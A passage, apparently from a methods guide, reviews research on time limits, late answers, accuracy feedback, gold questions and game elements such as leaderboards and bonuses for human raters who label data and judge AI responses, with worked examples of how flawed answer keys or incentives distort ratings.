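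Time limits can also stop raters from going back to check a response, for example if it disappears after one reading. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked mouse movements while people chose between two AI responses, and found that they re-read a response in roughly half of all trials. Raters agreed more when they had re-read and less when they had spent a long time reading. That doesn't prove that re-reading helps or that slowness hurts, since a difficult pair can both take longer to read and cause disagreement.

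Raters may complain about a time limit that is not the main problem. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had 60 seconds to answer questions about a passage, and some of them also read arguments for competing answers. Several said they had too little time for the arguments, so the researchers allowed 90 seconds on half of the examples in the next round. Accuracy rose most among judges who had no arguments to read, so a lack of time was probably not the main reason the arguments failed to help. Operators can test such complaints by giving raters more time on a random half of the items.

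### Expecting errors and correcting late answers

Unlike most operators, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, made the task so fast that every answer came late, and then worked out which image each answer belonged to. Workers watched a stream of images, each on screen for a tenth of a second, and pressed the spacebar whenever they saw, for example, a dog. The instructions warned them that they could not react to every correct image in time. The researchers still included a few images with known answers to catch workers who did not react at all.

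In a trial with coloured dots, workers pressed the key 378 milliseconds after the target appeared, on average, with a standard deviation of 92. By then several other images had gone past. The method spreads each key press over the recent images in proportion to

exp(−(delay − 378)² / (2 × 92²)),

where the delay is the time in milliseconds between the image's appearance and the key press. With these values, an image that appeared 400 milliseconds before the press gets about 42% of the credit, its neighbours at 300 and 500 get 30% and 18%, and the rest goes to images further away. One press is therefore ambiguous. But each worker sees the images in a different random order, so a real dog collects credit from everyone while its neighbours keep changing.

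Krishna and colleagues compared the fast stream with a conventional method in which three workers labelled each image at their own pace. The conventional method took 5.1 seconds of work per image, while the fast stream with five workers took half a second. Precision, the share of selected images that showed the target, was 97% with both methods. Recall, the share of targets found, was 96% with the conventional method and 81% with the fast stream. With ten workers per image, the fast stream's recall rose to 96%, and it was still about five times as fast as the conventional method.

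The method suits an operator who needs many correct examples and can accept missing some. It is much worse for detecting that something is absent. When the researchers asked workers to press the key if an image had no dog, recall was only 31%, and raising it to 90% required showing each image for half a second. A reviewer checking whether an AI agent skipped a safety step has a similar problem. The method also depends on a steady reaction time, which people have when they spot a dog but not when they compare two essays. Rewarding an AI agent while it is acting is a closer match, because people's signals also arrive after the behaviour they refer to.

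The fast group had different instructions, a different display and a statistical correction, and no group had the new instructions alone, so the experiment does not show that telling workers to expect errors made them faster or better. Krishna and colleagues did make one useful change to the display by briefly showing the last four images after each key press, so that workers could see that the system had caught the right one. When the screen had only confirmed the press, many workers worried that they had been too late, because another image had already replaced the one they meant.

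### Making raters wait

Some operators worry more about hasty answers than late ones. For *GameLabel-10K*, Zhou (2024) asked players of a mobile game to choose which of two AI-generated images better matched a written prompt. Zhou suspects that many players didn't read the prompt closely, and proposes a timer that would block answers for a short period. Players would then have less reason to skip the prompt, because skipping it would not save time. Zhou did not test the timer, and suggests recording the time spent on each label only as a future improvement.

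Some evidence suggests that very fast work is poor. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (2016), workers who judged 30 documents in under 500 seconds were all less than 80% accurate. Most of those who took longer scored between 60% and 100%, so a minimum time could screen out people who click at random, but it wouldn't show which of the remaining workers are accurate. It also can't make raters read, since they can look at another window until the time is up.

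Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, found that workers best judged whether a document fitted a search topic when they had 25 to 30 seconds per document. In the experiment that produced this figure, workers could not answer until the time was up, so some of the improvement may have come from preventing rushed answers rather than slow ones.

A minimum time has to suit the length of the text. In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) treated an answer as too fast if it took less than 350 milliseconds per word, or 3.5 seconds for a ten-word question. The same rule would require 315 seconds for two 450-word stories. The median time in the story study was about 312 seconds, so the rule would have rejected roughly half of its judgements. An operator should base the minimum on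 the times of raters whose accuracy is known, and set it low enough to catch only answers given too quickly for anyone to have read the text.

### What a lateness message might do

None of these experiments isolated the effect of telling raters that an answer was late. To do that, an operator would give all raters the same deadline, pay and treatment of late answers, but tell only a random half when an answer was late. Hidden gold questions would then show whether the message changed accuracy as well as speed.

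The nearest evidence comes from web survey experiments by Conrad and colleagues on people who answered too quickly. They randomly chose some respondents to receive a message whenever they answered in less than a minimum time. The message said that they seemed to have responded very quickly, asked them to give the question enough thought, and offered them the chance to go back. Ignoring it carried no penalty. These respondents rushed less on later questions than those who got no message, and they were not noticeably more likely to abandon the survey. Sending the message only the first time someone rushed also reduced rushing. One subgroup became more accurate on simple arithmetic questions.

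People will therefore change their pace even without losing money. But the message also asked for care and invited them to revise, so the remark about speed may not have been the only cause. A lateness message instead encourages raters to speed up. If they do, the headline experiment gives reason to expect more mistakes, even though fewer answers will be late. If they are already working as fast as they can, the message may only make them anxious. Telling them "Too late, your answer will not count" could do further harm, because workers on Mechanical Turk were less accurate when they expected their labels to be discarded.

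### Keeping, down-weighting or discarding late answers

Keeping late answers makes sense when the judgement is for training data and nothing depends on when it arrives. Slow answers are often answers to hard items. In the older image-labelling project that Lim and colleagues reanalysed, 2,425 of 2,543 people spent longer on the images they got wrong than on those they got right. Discarding late answers can therefore make a dataset look better just by removing hard items.

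Suppose that raters judge 800 easy items with 95% accuracy and 200 hard ones with 70% accuracy, and that 2% of the easy answers and 30% of the hard answers are late. If the late answers in each group are as accurate as the others, discarding them raises overall accuracy from 90% to 91.2%, even though the raters' judgement has not improved. It also removes 60 of the 200 hard answers, which may be the ones the developer most needs.

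Giving late answers less weight is reasonable if they are less accurate than on-time answers to the same items. For yes-or-no questions with independent raters, the best weight for an answer from someone who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). If on-time answers are 90% accurate and late ones 80%, a late answer should count for about 63% as much. But lateness is not a reliable sign of error in every task. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) examined 13 tasks in which workers matched names to web entries. Accuracy rose strongly with time in three of them and fell strongly in two. An operator without gold questions for the specific task therefore has no sound basis for choosing how much to discount late answers.

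When an answer comes days late, the rater's standards may have changed. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three people who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.98 for tweets they labelled within a minute of each other but 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Their speed on each tweet had no meaningful connection with agreement. The 0.98 might partly reflect people working together, so it does not prove that delay causes disagreement. Repeating a few earlier items in a late batch would show whether the rater's standards have changed.

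Discarding a late answer is easiest to justify when it can no longer affect the action under review. For example, a late rejection can't stop an email that an AI agent has already sent. The operator should still record the rejection, because it may reveal a mistake that needs correcting and can help measure the reviewer's accuracy. For risky actions, waiting for an answer is safer than treating silence as approval.

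Raters need to know about a deadline before they start if missing it affects their pay or the use of their work. Lim and colleagues argue that a task should not expire without payment, because the worker has already put in the effort. Operators who keep late answers at full weight have little reason to interrupt raters about each one, and can instead check the timing records for limits that are too tight. Operators who discard late answers should tell raters, or slow raters will go on doing work that nobody uses. A message can separate the use of the answer from the rater's pay: "This answer arrived after the limit, so we couldn't use it for this decision. You will still be paid, and you don't need to rush the next one." Telling raters not to rush is honest only if the operator is willing to extend the limit.

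## Telling raters how accurate they are

Raters may repeat the same mistake for months if nobody points it out. Accuracy feedback can help, but not always. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 607 measurements of how feedback affected people's performance. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a middling performer above about 66% of people who got none. But in more than a third of the measurements, performance got worse. Neither chance nor the difference between positive and negative feedback explained these declines. Feedback helped less as it drew people's attention away from the task and towards themselves, which is one reason to be wary of ranking raters. The meta-analysis predates online rating work, so it doesn't establish how often feedback to raters would make their judgements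 worse.

### Two experiments in which work improved

Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues built Shepherd, a system that sends crowd workers an assessment of their work between tasks. In their 2012 paper, *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, 207 people on Mechanical Turk wrote reviews of products they owned and were paid $1.50 for completing six. One group received no feedback. A second group checked each of their own reviews against a list of features of good reviews, such as comparisons with other products. A third received the same checklist filled in by an expert, with a score out of nine and written comments. The expert assessed each review while the worker wrote the next one.

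| | No assessment | Self-assessment | Expert assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers analysed | 49 | 20 | 36 |
| Average rating by an expert (out of 9) | 5.69 | 6.35 | 6.01 |
| Change in rating with each further review | −0.03 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Workers who dropped out | 47% | 78% | 61% |

The ratings are for first drafts, so the workers' later corrections do not affect them. Workers revised much more often after expert assessment than after self-assessment (56.5% versus 24.8%), but the quality of their work did not clearly differ. The expert spent about 60 hours over seven days on the assessments.

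The dropout figures make the benefit uncertain. As Dow and colleagues acknowledge, weak writers may have left when they realised that someone would assess them or they had to assess themselves. The researchers also excluded people who left the two assessed groups before an assessment could affect their work, but kept early leavers in the group without assessment. The paper reports the overall difference between the groups as significant at the 5% level, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053. Crowd workers who later judged the same reviews gave all three groups similar ratings.

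Unlike product reviews, the task in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) has an answer key. Workers drew a box around every face in photographs containing between 1 and 14 faces. The score for each face was the area where the worker's box and the correct box overlapped, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero. A box of the right size placed a tenth of its width too far to one side would score 82%.

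Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose, and the researchers tried several standard remedies.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task, with one rate for up to 7 faces and a higher rate for more | 73.7% |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1% |
| Low basic pay, with a bonus for each correct face | 59.5% |
| Jobs of up to three faces, located beforehand by other workers | 71.7% |
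| Several workers in turn adding to the same image | 55.6% |
| Visible gold on one image in five | 75.5% |
| Visible gold with a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3% |

As soon as workers submitted a visible gold image, they saw the correct boxes alongside their own, a score for each face, how many faces they had missed and how many boxes they had drawn where there was no face. Visible gold was the only standard method that beat the ordinary task. The improved version raised the score by 5.6 percentage points, a relative gain of about 7.5%.

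Corrections may not explain all of the improvement. Even the simpler version warned workers that they would lose future tasks if their results were poor. When the researchers replaced the warning with a bonus, the average was 74.7%, not significantly different from the score with the warning. The improved version also gave extra gold questions to people who failed one, and blocked those who failed three in a row and had a low average. Hettiachchi and colleagues never tested corrections without a reward or a threat, so their experiment can't separate the effect of learning from that of incentives. Some of the gain may also have come from poor workers leaving. Only 24 people worked on the ordinary version, so a few unusually careless workers could have lowered its average.

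### When a score does not raise accuracy

Hijikata and Ishizaki did test giving workers a score without a reward in *Influence of deliverable evaluation feedback and additional reward on worker's motivation* (2025). They asked people on CrowdWorks, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, to tell two similar species of fleabane apart. An explanation of how to distinguish the flowers stayed on the screen throughout. The abstract lists 645 workers, but the paper's counts for the first round add up to 845.

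Each worker labelled 20 flowers for 50 yen and could then stop or label another 20 for the same pay. Between the rounds, some workers saw their percentage of correct answers and others got no feedback. Another group saw their percentage and could earn a further 25 yen by scoring at least 80%. The researchers also used 80% as the cutoff between high and low scorers.

| | No score shown | Score shown | Score and reward |
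|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers who continued | 80% | 85% | 71% |
| High scorers' accuracy, first and second rounds | 86%, 86% | 86%, 86% | 87%, 85% |
| Low scorers who continued | 82% | 80% | 61% |
| Low scorers' accuracy, first and second rounds | 64%, 79% | 67%, 80% | 66%, 85% |

Seeing a score made no difference to accuracy. Hijikata and Ishizaki conclude that it encouraged good workers to continue, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They compared each group's rate with the combined rate for all three groups, which the reward group had lowered. The paper's figures imply somewhat more than a hundred high scorers per group, and in groups that size the gap between 80% and 85% could easily be due to chance.

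Low scorers improved by 15 percentage points even when they saw no score. This was probably due partly to practice and partly to chance, because people who have an unlucky first round are more likely to land in the low group and will usually do better next time. An operator who sends warnings only to raters with bad scores will see a similar recovery and may wrongly credit the warnings. Withholding the warning from a random half of those raters would show whether it helps.

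The reward group's low scorers reached 85% in the second round, but 39% of the low scorers had left by then. Those who stayed may have been the ones who expected to earn the bonus. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how much individual workers improved.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger experiment with a similar result. In it, 1,134 Mechanical Turk workers decided whether short descriptions matched parts of images. Each batch of 58 contained three gold questions, and a worker's rating was the percentage they got right of their latest 30 gold questions. Workers needed a rating of either 96% or 70%, depending on their group, to have their work accepted. Within each group, some could see their rating and the rating they needed, and the rest learned only whether each batch had passed.

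Average accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, and neither the standard nor seeing the rating had a significant effect on it. The high standard mainly affected who kept working. Of the 267 people who could see that they needed a rating of 96%, 200 stopped working once theirs fell below it.

These workers had little room to improve, and their gold questions were deliberately obvious. One paired the words "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about feedback on difficult judgements, but it suggests that people who need only 70% to pass do not automatically limit their effort to what that score requires.

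Hata and colleagues also followed workers on three real projects lasting three to nine months. People who completed at least 100 tasks writing questions and answers about images began with 88.4% accuracy and ended with 87.5%. Among those who completed at least 200, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy near the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. On routine work like this, an operator may gain more from choosing raters carefully at the start than from sending them scores for months. However, these workers had all chosen to stay and had good approval records before they began, so accuracy could be less steady in a less selected workforce.

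### Finding out what the rater lacks

The results are easier to reconcile if raters make mistakes for different reasons. A rater may not understand what the operator wants, may understand but not try, or may try but be unable to judge correctly. Accuracy feedback can help in each case, but what it has to contain depends on the reason for the mistake.

Someone drawing boxes around faces can't tell from the word "face" whether to include the hair, but seeing a correct box shows them. Corrections probably help most quickly when the task is unclear, but if many raters make the same mistake, fixing the instructions for everyone takes less work. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* compared different instructions using 14,040 images labelled by 156 professional annotators and 708 crowd workers. Adding example images to the text instructions significantly improved their work.

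Feedback may help raters who aren't trying mainly by telling them that someone is checking. The improved visible gold helped most on images with many faces, where workers had the most to gain from stopping early. Their running score was tied to money, so leaving faces out cost them. This fits the earlier finding that Mechanical Turk workers marked tumour cells less carefully when they expected nobody to keep their labels. If the problem is a lack of effort, an operator may get the same improvement by announcing regular checks, without explaining each mistake.

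The better flower labellers seem to have reached the limit of their skill. They had the instructions and had done well on the first round, but their accuracy stayed at about 86%. A worker who is given a score of 85% learns that three of the 20 answers were wrong, but not which three or what to look for next time. Raters in this position need to see the flowers they got wrong with the distinguishing features pointed out. If that fails too, the operator needs raters with more expertise.

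Before paying for a feedback system, an operator can test whether its raters' mistakes come from low effort, an unclear task or limited skill. It would give raters items they had previously got wrong, without revealing the answers. A random third of the raters would get extra time and a bonus for accuracy, another third would get worked examples of similar items, and the rest would simply try again. Because raters might improve through practice or luck, the operator would compare the first two groups with the third. A larger improvement with the bonus would suggest that effort was lacking, and a larger improvement with the examples would suggest that the task was unclear. If neither group did better than the third, the limit is probably skill.

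### How soon to tell them

Psychologists have studied the timing of feedback by teaching people to sort simple pictures into categories. Some categories follow a rule that people can state, such as "long lines belong in group A". Others depend on a combination of features that is hard to put into words. For example, a line might belong in group A when its length and angle, measured on suitable scales, add up to more than a certain amount. People can learn such categories from repeated correction without being able to explain how they decide, which psychologists call information-integration learning.

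Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, compared immediate feedback with feedback after a short delay. The delay did not affect accuracy on categories that followed a stated rule, but reduced it on categories that people had to learn by feel. The pattern of answers showed that people with delayed feedback had relied more on simple rules, which did not suit the task.

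*A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* (Valentin, Maddox and Ashby, 2014) reports that learning by feel is best when feedback arrives half a second after the answer and is much worse with delays of 2.5 seconds or more. Rule learning holds up with delays of as much as ten seconds. The usual explanation is that learning by feel depends on traces of recent brain activity that fade within seconds, while people can keep a rule in mind until the feedback arrives.

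Operators more often send results in batches, and batching harmed learning even more. In *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, by Smith, Boomer and colleagues, people received results only at the end of each block of trials, with right and wrong answers grouped separately. This eliminated learning by feel but left rule learning intact. *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* describes similar results when feedback arrived after every six items, or just one item late.

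Some psychologists doubt that two kinds of learning explain this. The rules in these experiments usually concerned one feature, while the other categories combined two, so delay may simply hurt performance on harder tasks. *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback* describes an experiment by Le Pelley and colleagues that added a rule with two features. Deferred feedback affected the two-feature rule and the categories learned by feel in much the same way. But Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, point out that that experiment also used different pictures from the original, so it was unclear which change mattered. Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009), in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, found that delay could also harm rule learning when the task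 put a heavy load on working memory.

An operator can act on these findings without settling the dispute, since both explanations favour quick feedback when a judgement combines several features. A guideline such as "mark the answer unsupported if the cited page does not contain the claim" contains an explicit test, so raters can still learn it from a report at the end of the day. Condescension is harder to define, so raters may have to learn to recognise it from examples. They should then get the result straight after answering, while the text is still on the screen. If the results come later, raters may settle on a crude rule, such as treating every short answer as condescending. Rewriting part of the guideline as an explicit rule would make quick feedback less necessary. If a guideline has many criteria, feedback on one criterion at a time would give raters less to hold in memory.

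The laboratory delays should not be used as targets for rating AI answers. Participants sorted simple pictures one after another, whereas a rater may spend minutes on two long responses, and nobody knows whether a further two seconds would matter. The timing of feedback also has different effects when people learn facts. Smith and Kimball (2010) found that delaying feedback helped people retain facts they had already got right, but hardly affected whether they corrected their errors. In *The role of feedback during academic testing*, students repeated the fewest mistakes on a final exam after immediate feedback. Neither result gives a reason to delay feedback meant to correct raters' mistakes.

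### How often and in how much detail

Hettiachchi and colleagues tried three schedules for visible gold. Some workers got all of it at the start, and others got it on one image in five throughout. The rest got it at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, then on one image in twenty after the fiftieth. Average scores were almost identical, between 75.5% and 75.7%. But accuracy fell later in the job among workers who saw gold only at the start, and stayed steady among the others. Over 100 images, the third schedule needed 11 gold images rather than 20. For a long job, it seems sensible to correct raters often at first and then occasionally for as long as they work.

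The content of each correction also matters. *Assessing the Influence of Feedback Strategies on Errors in Crowdsourced Annotation* (Libreros, Gamboa and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training crowd workers to annotate tumour images. Some workers had basic training, and others had training based on mistakes that earlier workers had made. The researchers also tested instant feedback during training and during the task. It reduced errors on difficult images, and the researchers concluded that it held workers' attention better when it included other people's mistakes. Showing raters common mistakes can warn them before they make the same ones, and it lets an operator criticise an answer without criticising the person reading the message. An operator can collect common mistakes from a pilot round at little cost.

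Percentages are easy to produce but often say little. If a rater's true accuracy is p, the typical chance error in a score based on n gold questions is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a rater who is right 90% of the time, the standard error of the score is 6.7 percentage points with 20 questions and 3 points with 100. A rater's score could therefore drop from 95% to 85% between two short rounds even if the quality of their work hasn't changed. Strict standards make the problem worse. The 96% standard that Hata and colleagues used allowed one mistake in 30 gold questions. Someone who is right 95% of the time would miss that standard on about 45% of sets of 30, and someone who is right 98% of the time would miss it on about 12%. The researchers relaxed the standard by accepting any batch whose three gold answers were all correct.

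Until a rater has answered enough questions for a stable score, a message about one item is more useful than a score: "You marked this claim as supported, but the cited page gives the date as 2019. Please check dates against the source." This kind of message keeps attention on the task, which Kluger and DeNisi's results support, and gives the rater something to do differently.

Where no expert is available, raters can go over their own work with a checklist. In Dow and colleagues' study, this took no expert time during the task, and the self-assessors got the highest ratings, though from only 20 people. But the self-assessors scored their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did, so an operator shouldn't use such scores to measure accuracy or set pay. The operator needs other methods to monitor raters' work without an answer key.

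### When gold questions teach the wrong lesson

Raters learn whatever patterns the gold set contains, including unintended ones. Suppose half the gold items are unsafe answers, chosen because they are memorable, but only one in a hundred live answers is unsafe. Raters will expect unsafe answers too often and may reject good ones. If every unsafe example is about weapons, they may also learn to look for weapons and miss dangerous medical advice. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that the choice of examples can bias workers, and advise operators to include unusual and ambiguous cases.

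Scoring raters also leads them to focus on what the score measures. In the long-running projects, workers' image descriptions stayed accurate but became slightly more repetitive, and about 7% of the workers reused phrases that would fit almost any image. Those workers could have passed every accuracy check while supplying descriptions that were nearly useless as training data.

Raters can also learn to recognise gold items. Once the operator reveals that an item was a test, raters can remember it or tell others, and browser add-ons can flag it automatically. If one in every five tasks comes from a pool of 50 gold items, a rater will have seen each item four times on average after 1,000 tasks. A rater who remembers the answers to half of the items and gets 80% of the rest right will score 90%, although their accuracy on live work is still 80%. Hata and colleagues wrote 11,290 gold items to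 prevent this. An operator with fewer should at least keep some that it never reveals as tests, and use only those to judge whether the feedback is working.

A wrong answer key does more damage, because it makes careful raters careless. In an invented example, raters compare two AI answers to a user who asks when a company's founder died, based on a document that does not say. One answer says the document does not give the date, and the other makes one up. The person who wrote the key skimmed the document and chose the made-up date because it answered the question directly. Two of the 20 gold questions contain this mistake.

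A rater who reads carefully picks the honest answer both times and is told: "Incorrect. The better answer gives the user the date." If all their other answers match the key, they score 90%. A rater who learns from the feedback to choose answers that confidently state a date scores 100%. If the operator pays a bonus for scoring 95%, only raters who repeat the key's mistake can earn it.

Suppose that 100 live comparisons involve missing information, and three raters judge each one. Before the feedback, each rater wrongly prefers the invented answer 10% of the time, independently of the others, so the majority vote is wrong on about three of the 100. If all three learn the false lesson completely, it is wrong on all 100. Their agreement on these items rises from 82% to 100% and their gold scores improve, so the training would look successful by the usual statistics, but a reward model fitted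 to the results would favour made-up dates.

Scattered mistakes in an answer key should do less harm than consistent ones, because they give raters no pattern to learn. That may be why Freedman and colleagues found that false feedback had no significant effect on accuracy in their image-matching game. But a key written by one person is likely to reflect that person's habits, which raters can learn.

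Visible gold questions have an advantage over hidden ones because raters who see a wrong answer key can object to it. The operator should let raters flag an item without losing pay, and ask a second expert to answer every gold question without seeing the key. It should prioritise checking items that its most accurate raters keep getting "wrong". After correcting a key, it should tell everyone who saw the old answer, restore any pay they lost, and recheck similar judgements they made after seeing it.

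## Adding points, rankings and game elements

Operators can also add game elements to feedback, such as points for labels, badges for reaching a target, a leaderboard or a display of how much work remains. They use these to keep raters working, often at less cost than raising pay. The effect on accuracy depends largely on what raters are rewarded for.

### What each mechanic rewards

| What earns the reward | Typical design | What raters will probably do more of |
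|---|---|---|
| Volume | Points per label, levels, progress bars | Hurry, and skip items that take long |
| Speed | Time bonuses | Answer on first impressions |
| Agreement | Points for matching other raters | Guess what most people will say |
| Measured accuracy | Points for correct gold answers | Take care, but also learn to recognise gold questions |

Points and rankings reward different things in different systems. Reputation scores in Community Notes, the crowd-written fact-checks on X, reward a kind of agreement, while competitive displays for people training an AI agent may rank them by how well the agent performs. Measured accuracy is usually closest to what the operator wants, but measuring it requires an answer key. Preference ratings don't have one, so bonus contracts for preference raters must reward something else.

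### When guessing earns more than care

Suppose raters earn 10 points per label on a yes-or-no task. A careful rater takes 30 seconds per label and is right 90% of the time, while a rater who guesses takes 5 seconds and is right 50% of the time. In an hour, the careful rater earns 1,200 points and the guesser earns 7,200. If only correct labels earned points, the guesser would still earn more, with 3,600 points to the careful rater's 1,080.

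Now suppose the operator makes one label in ten a hidden gold question and deducts F points for each wrong gold answer. A rater who completes n labels an hour with an error rate of e then earns

points per hour = n × (10 − 0.1 × e × F).

| | Labels per hour | No penalty | 200-point penalty | 400-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 720 | 7,200 | 0 | −7,200 |
| Skimming | 240 | 2,400 | 1,440 | 480 |
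| Careful work | 120 | 1,200 | 960 | 720 |

Careful work scores higher than guessing once the penalty for a wrong answer on a gold question exceeds about 172 points, but it scores higher than skimming only above 333 points. An operator who considers only guessing will therefore set the penalty too low. High penalties also make scores depend heavily on luck. A careful rater sees about 12 gold questions an hour and will get three or more wrong in roughly one hour out of nine. At 400 points each, those mistakes would cancel everything the rater earned in that hour.

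Limiting everyone to 120 labels an hour would allow a much smaller penalty. Guessers and skimmers could no longer earn extra points through speed, so any penalty would make careful work the best way to score. They could still save time by hurrying, though, and the operator would get fewer labels from raters who are both fast and accurate.

### Achievements among volunteers

Lee, Dugan and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on Motivational Feedback for Crowdsourced Workers*, tested achievement displays for six months on an internal IBM website. Employees judged whether Twitter accounts belonged to a colleague, an IBM group, a former employee or someone unconnected with the company. They were not paid for this. Of the 3,144 people who signed up, 437 completed at least one task.

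The site randomly gave each new user one of seven displays. The control group saw no feedback. Other users saw individual achievements (how many accounts they had identified), social achievements (how many employees everyone had found together) or both. Each of these three displays also had a version with game elements, which added a level badge to the individual achievements and a leaderboard to the social ones.

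Game elements increased motivation overall, and social achievements with a leaderboard worked best over the longer period. Showing individual and social achievements together was less effective and could encourage users to game the system. Random assignment and a control group make this good evidence that the displays caused the differences in how much people did. But there were only 437 active users, or about 60 per display, which is too few to rank seven designs with much confidence.

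The level badge also shows how a reward can favour one answer over another. It showed users how many more employees they had to identify to reach the next level, so marking an account as unconnected with IBM apparently brought them no closer. Yet more than a quarter of the accounts they classified were unconnected. IBM had some protection against false matches, because the site emailed each matched employee, who could reject the match. An operator who gives safety raters a badge for every harmful answer they find would create the same incentive without that protection, because a good answer wrongly flagged as harmful has no owner who could reject the flag.

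### Leaderboards and bonuses for paid workers

*A Little Competition Never Hurt Anyone’s Relevance Assessments* (Jin, Carman and Xie, 2016) tested leaderboards on CrowdFlower, a site for paid online tasks. Workers judged whether documents were highly relevant, relevant or irrelevant to a search, and the researchers compared their answers with those of expert assessors. Guessing would give about 33% accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned workers to groups, updated the scores after every page of five documents, and in some groups offered $1 to the ten best workers.

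| Experiment | What workers saw | Workers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | No feedback | 44 | 45.4% |
| | Own accuracy and the group's average | 40 | 43.2% |
| | Leaderboard by accuracy | 48 | 47.9% |
| | Leaderboard by number correct | 39 | 47.1% |
| Bonus for some groups | No leaderboard or bonus | 26 | 42.2% |
| | Bonus only | 28 | 42.6% |
| | Bonus and leaderboard by accuracy | 27 | 43.8% |
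| | Bonus and leaderboard by number correct | 33 | 46.9% |
| Bonus and test questions | No leaderboard | 92 | 51.2% |
| | Leaderboard by number correct | 105 | 52.9% |

Only the difference in the last experiment was statistically significant (p = 0.039). That experiment was a larger repeat of a test in which the leaderboard had raised accuracy by 2.3 points (p = 0.071). Workers in both groups had to pass a quiz and keep answering test questions correctly, so the leaderboard seems to have improved accuracy slightly beyond what ordinary quality control achieved.

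Jin and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that workers appear to need a bonus before a leaderboard improves their accuracy. They acknowledge that the evidence for this was not significant. The accuracy leaderboard raised accuracy by 2.5 points without a bonus and by 1.7 points with one in the final experiment. The result without a bonus may have missed significance only because the groups were about half the size. To find out whether the bonus matters, an operator would have to test leaderboards with and without it in the same large experiment.

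The experiments provide little evidence on whether a leaderboard makes workers judge more documents, because the researchers did not test this and workers could judge at most about 100. The researchers also excluded anyone who judged fewer than 50, so some of the apparent gain in accuracy could come from low-ranked workers giving up early.

Ranking by accuracy has another problem, since a worker can get a few answers right by luck and then stop. To reduce this advantage, the researchers used the score

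score = (correct answers + 5/3) / (answers + 5).

A worker with five correct answers out of five gets 67% instead of 100%, but still ranks above a worker with 60 correct out of 100, who gets 59%. Requiring a minimum number of answers before anyone appears on the board would more reliably prevent lucky beginners from ranking too high.

### Showing raters whether they are winning

*How (not) to Incent Crowd Workers* (Straub, Gimpel and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments that support the worry that people at the bottom of a ranking leave. The researchers asked 874 Mechanical Turk workers to move on-screen sliders to their midpoints. The researchers counted only correctly placed sliders, so the experiments measured quantity and can't show whether competition would make a difficult judgement more or less accurate.

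In the first experiment, 149 workers spent two minutes earning 2 cents per slider and another two minutes competing for a $1 prize. Each competed against an earlier worker's recorded result, which they could not see until the end. The 149 workers averaged just under 28 sliders under both arrangements, so the tournament did not increase output over pay per slider.

In the second experiment, 331 workers competed for three minutes. A randomly chosen control group could not see the opponent's score, while the others watched the score of a weak, average or strong opponent. Workers who saw a weak opponent tended to stay but complete fewer sliders, and those who saw an average or strong one were more likely to quit. Overall, seeing the score reduced output by an estimated 2.8 sliders per worker. This result was significant at the 10% threshold Straub and colleagues used, but not at the usual 5%.

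In a third experiment, with 394 workers, the researchers tried to make the contest closer by matching some workers with opponents who had performed about as well as they had in a practice round. Seeing the score still lowered output, and matching did not prevent workers from quitting.

These contests were short, had two competitors and gave the loser nothing. A leaderboard that runs for weeks gives people more time to recover, and those who can't win may still compete for tenth place. But an operator who wants a contest can hide the standings until it ends, so that raters don't learn partway through that they have already lost or can relax.

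### Making raters curious

In *Curiosity Killed the Cat, but Makes Crowdwork Better*, Law, Yin and colleagues used curiosity rather than status to motivate workers. They paid Mechanical Turk workers 45 cents to transcribe three short audio clips, then 1 cent for each further clip, up to 30. The clips came from an article about the tennis player Roger Federer, read aloud and cut into pieces.

The researchers randomly assigned 496 workers to five groups. The control group only transcribed. The other four were also asked who the article was about and could enter guesses. In one of these groups, the article's text appeared as workers transcribed it. In two others, workers uncovered a photograph of Federer piece by piece, with the pieces either in place or scrambled.

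| Display | Average clips completed | Finished all 30 | Median error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No puzzle | 15.9 | 31% | 4.29% |
| Question only | 16.0 | 29% | 3.91% |
| Question and article text | 18.9 | 47% | 3.55% |
| Question and photograph | 16.5 | 36% | 3.96% |
| Question and scrambled photograph | 19.0 | 47% | 3.54% |

The two best puzzles raised the share of workers who finished by 16 percentage points, while error rates did not differ significantly. The evidence for this increase is fairly good but not conclusive. The share who finished varied significantly across the five groups (p = 0.02), but no single puzzle differed significantly from the control once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The two best puzzles did show clear effects in another analysis, which adjusted for workers' enjoyment, effort and sense of competence. However, workers rated these after the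 task, so the puzzles could have influenced the ratings.

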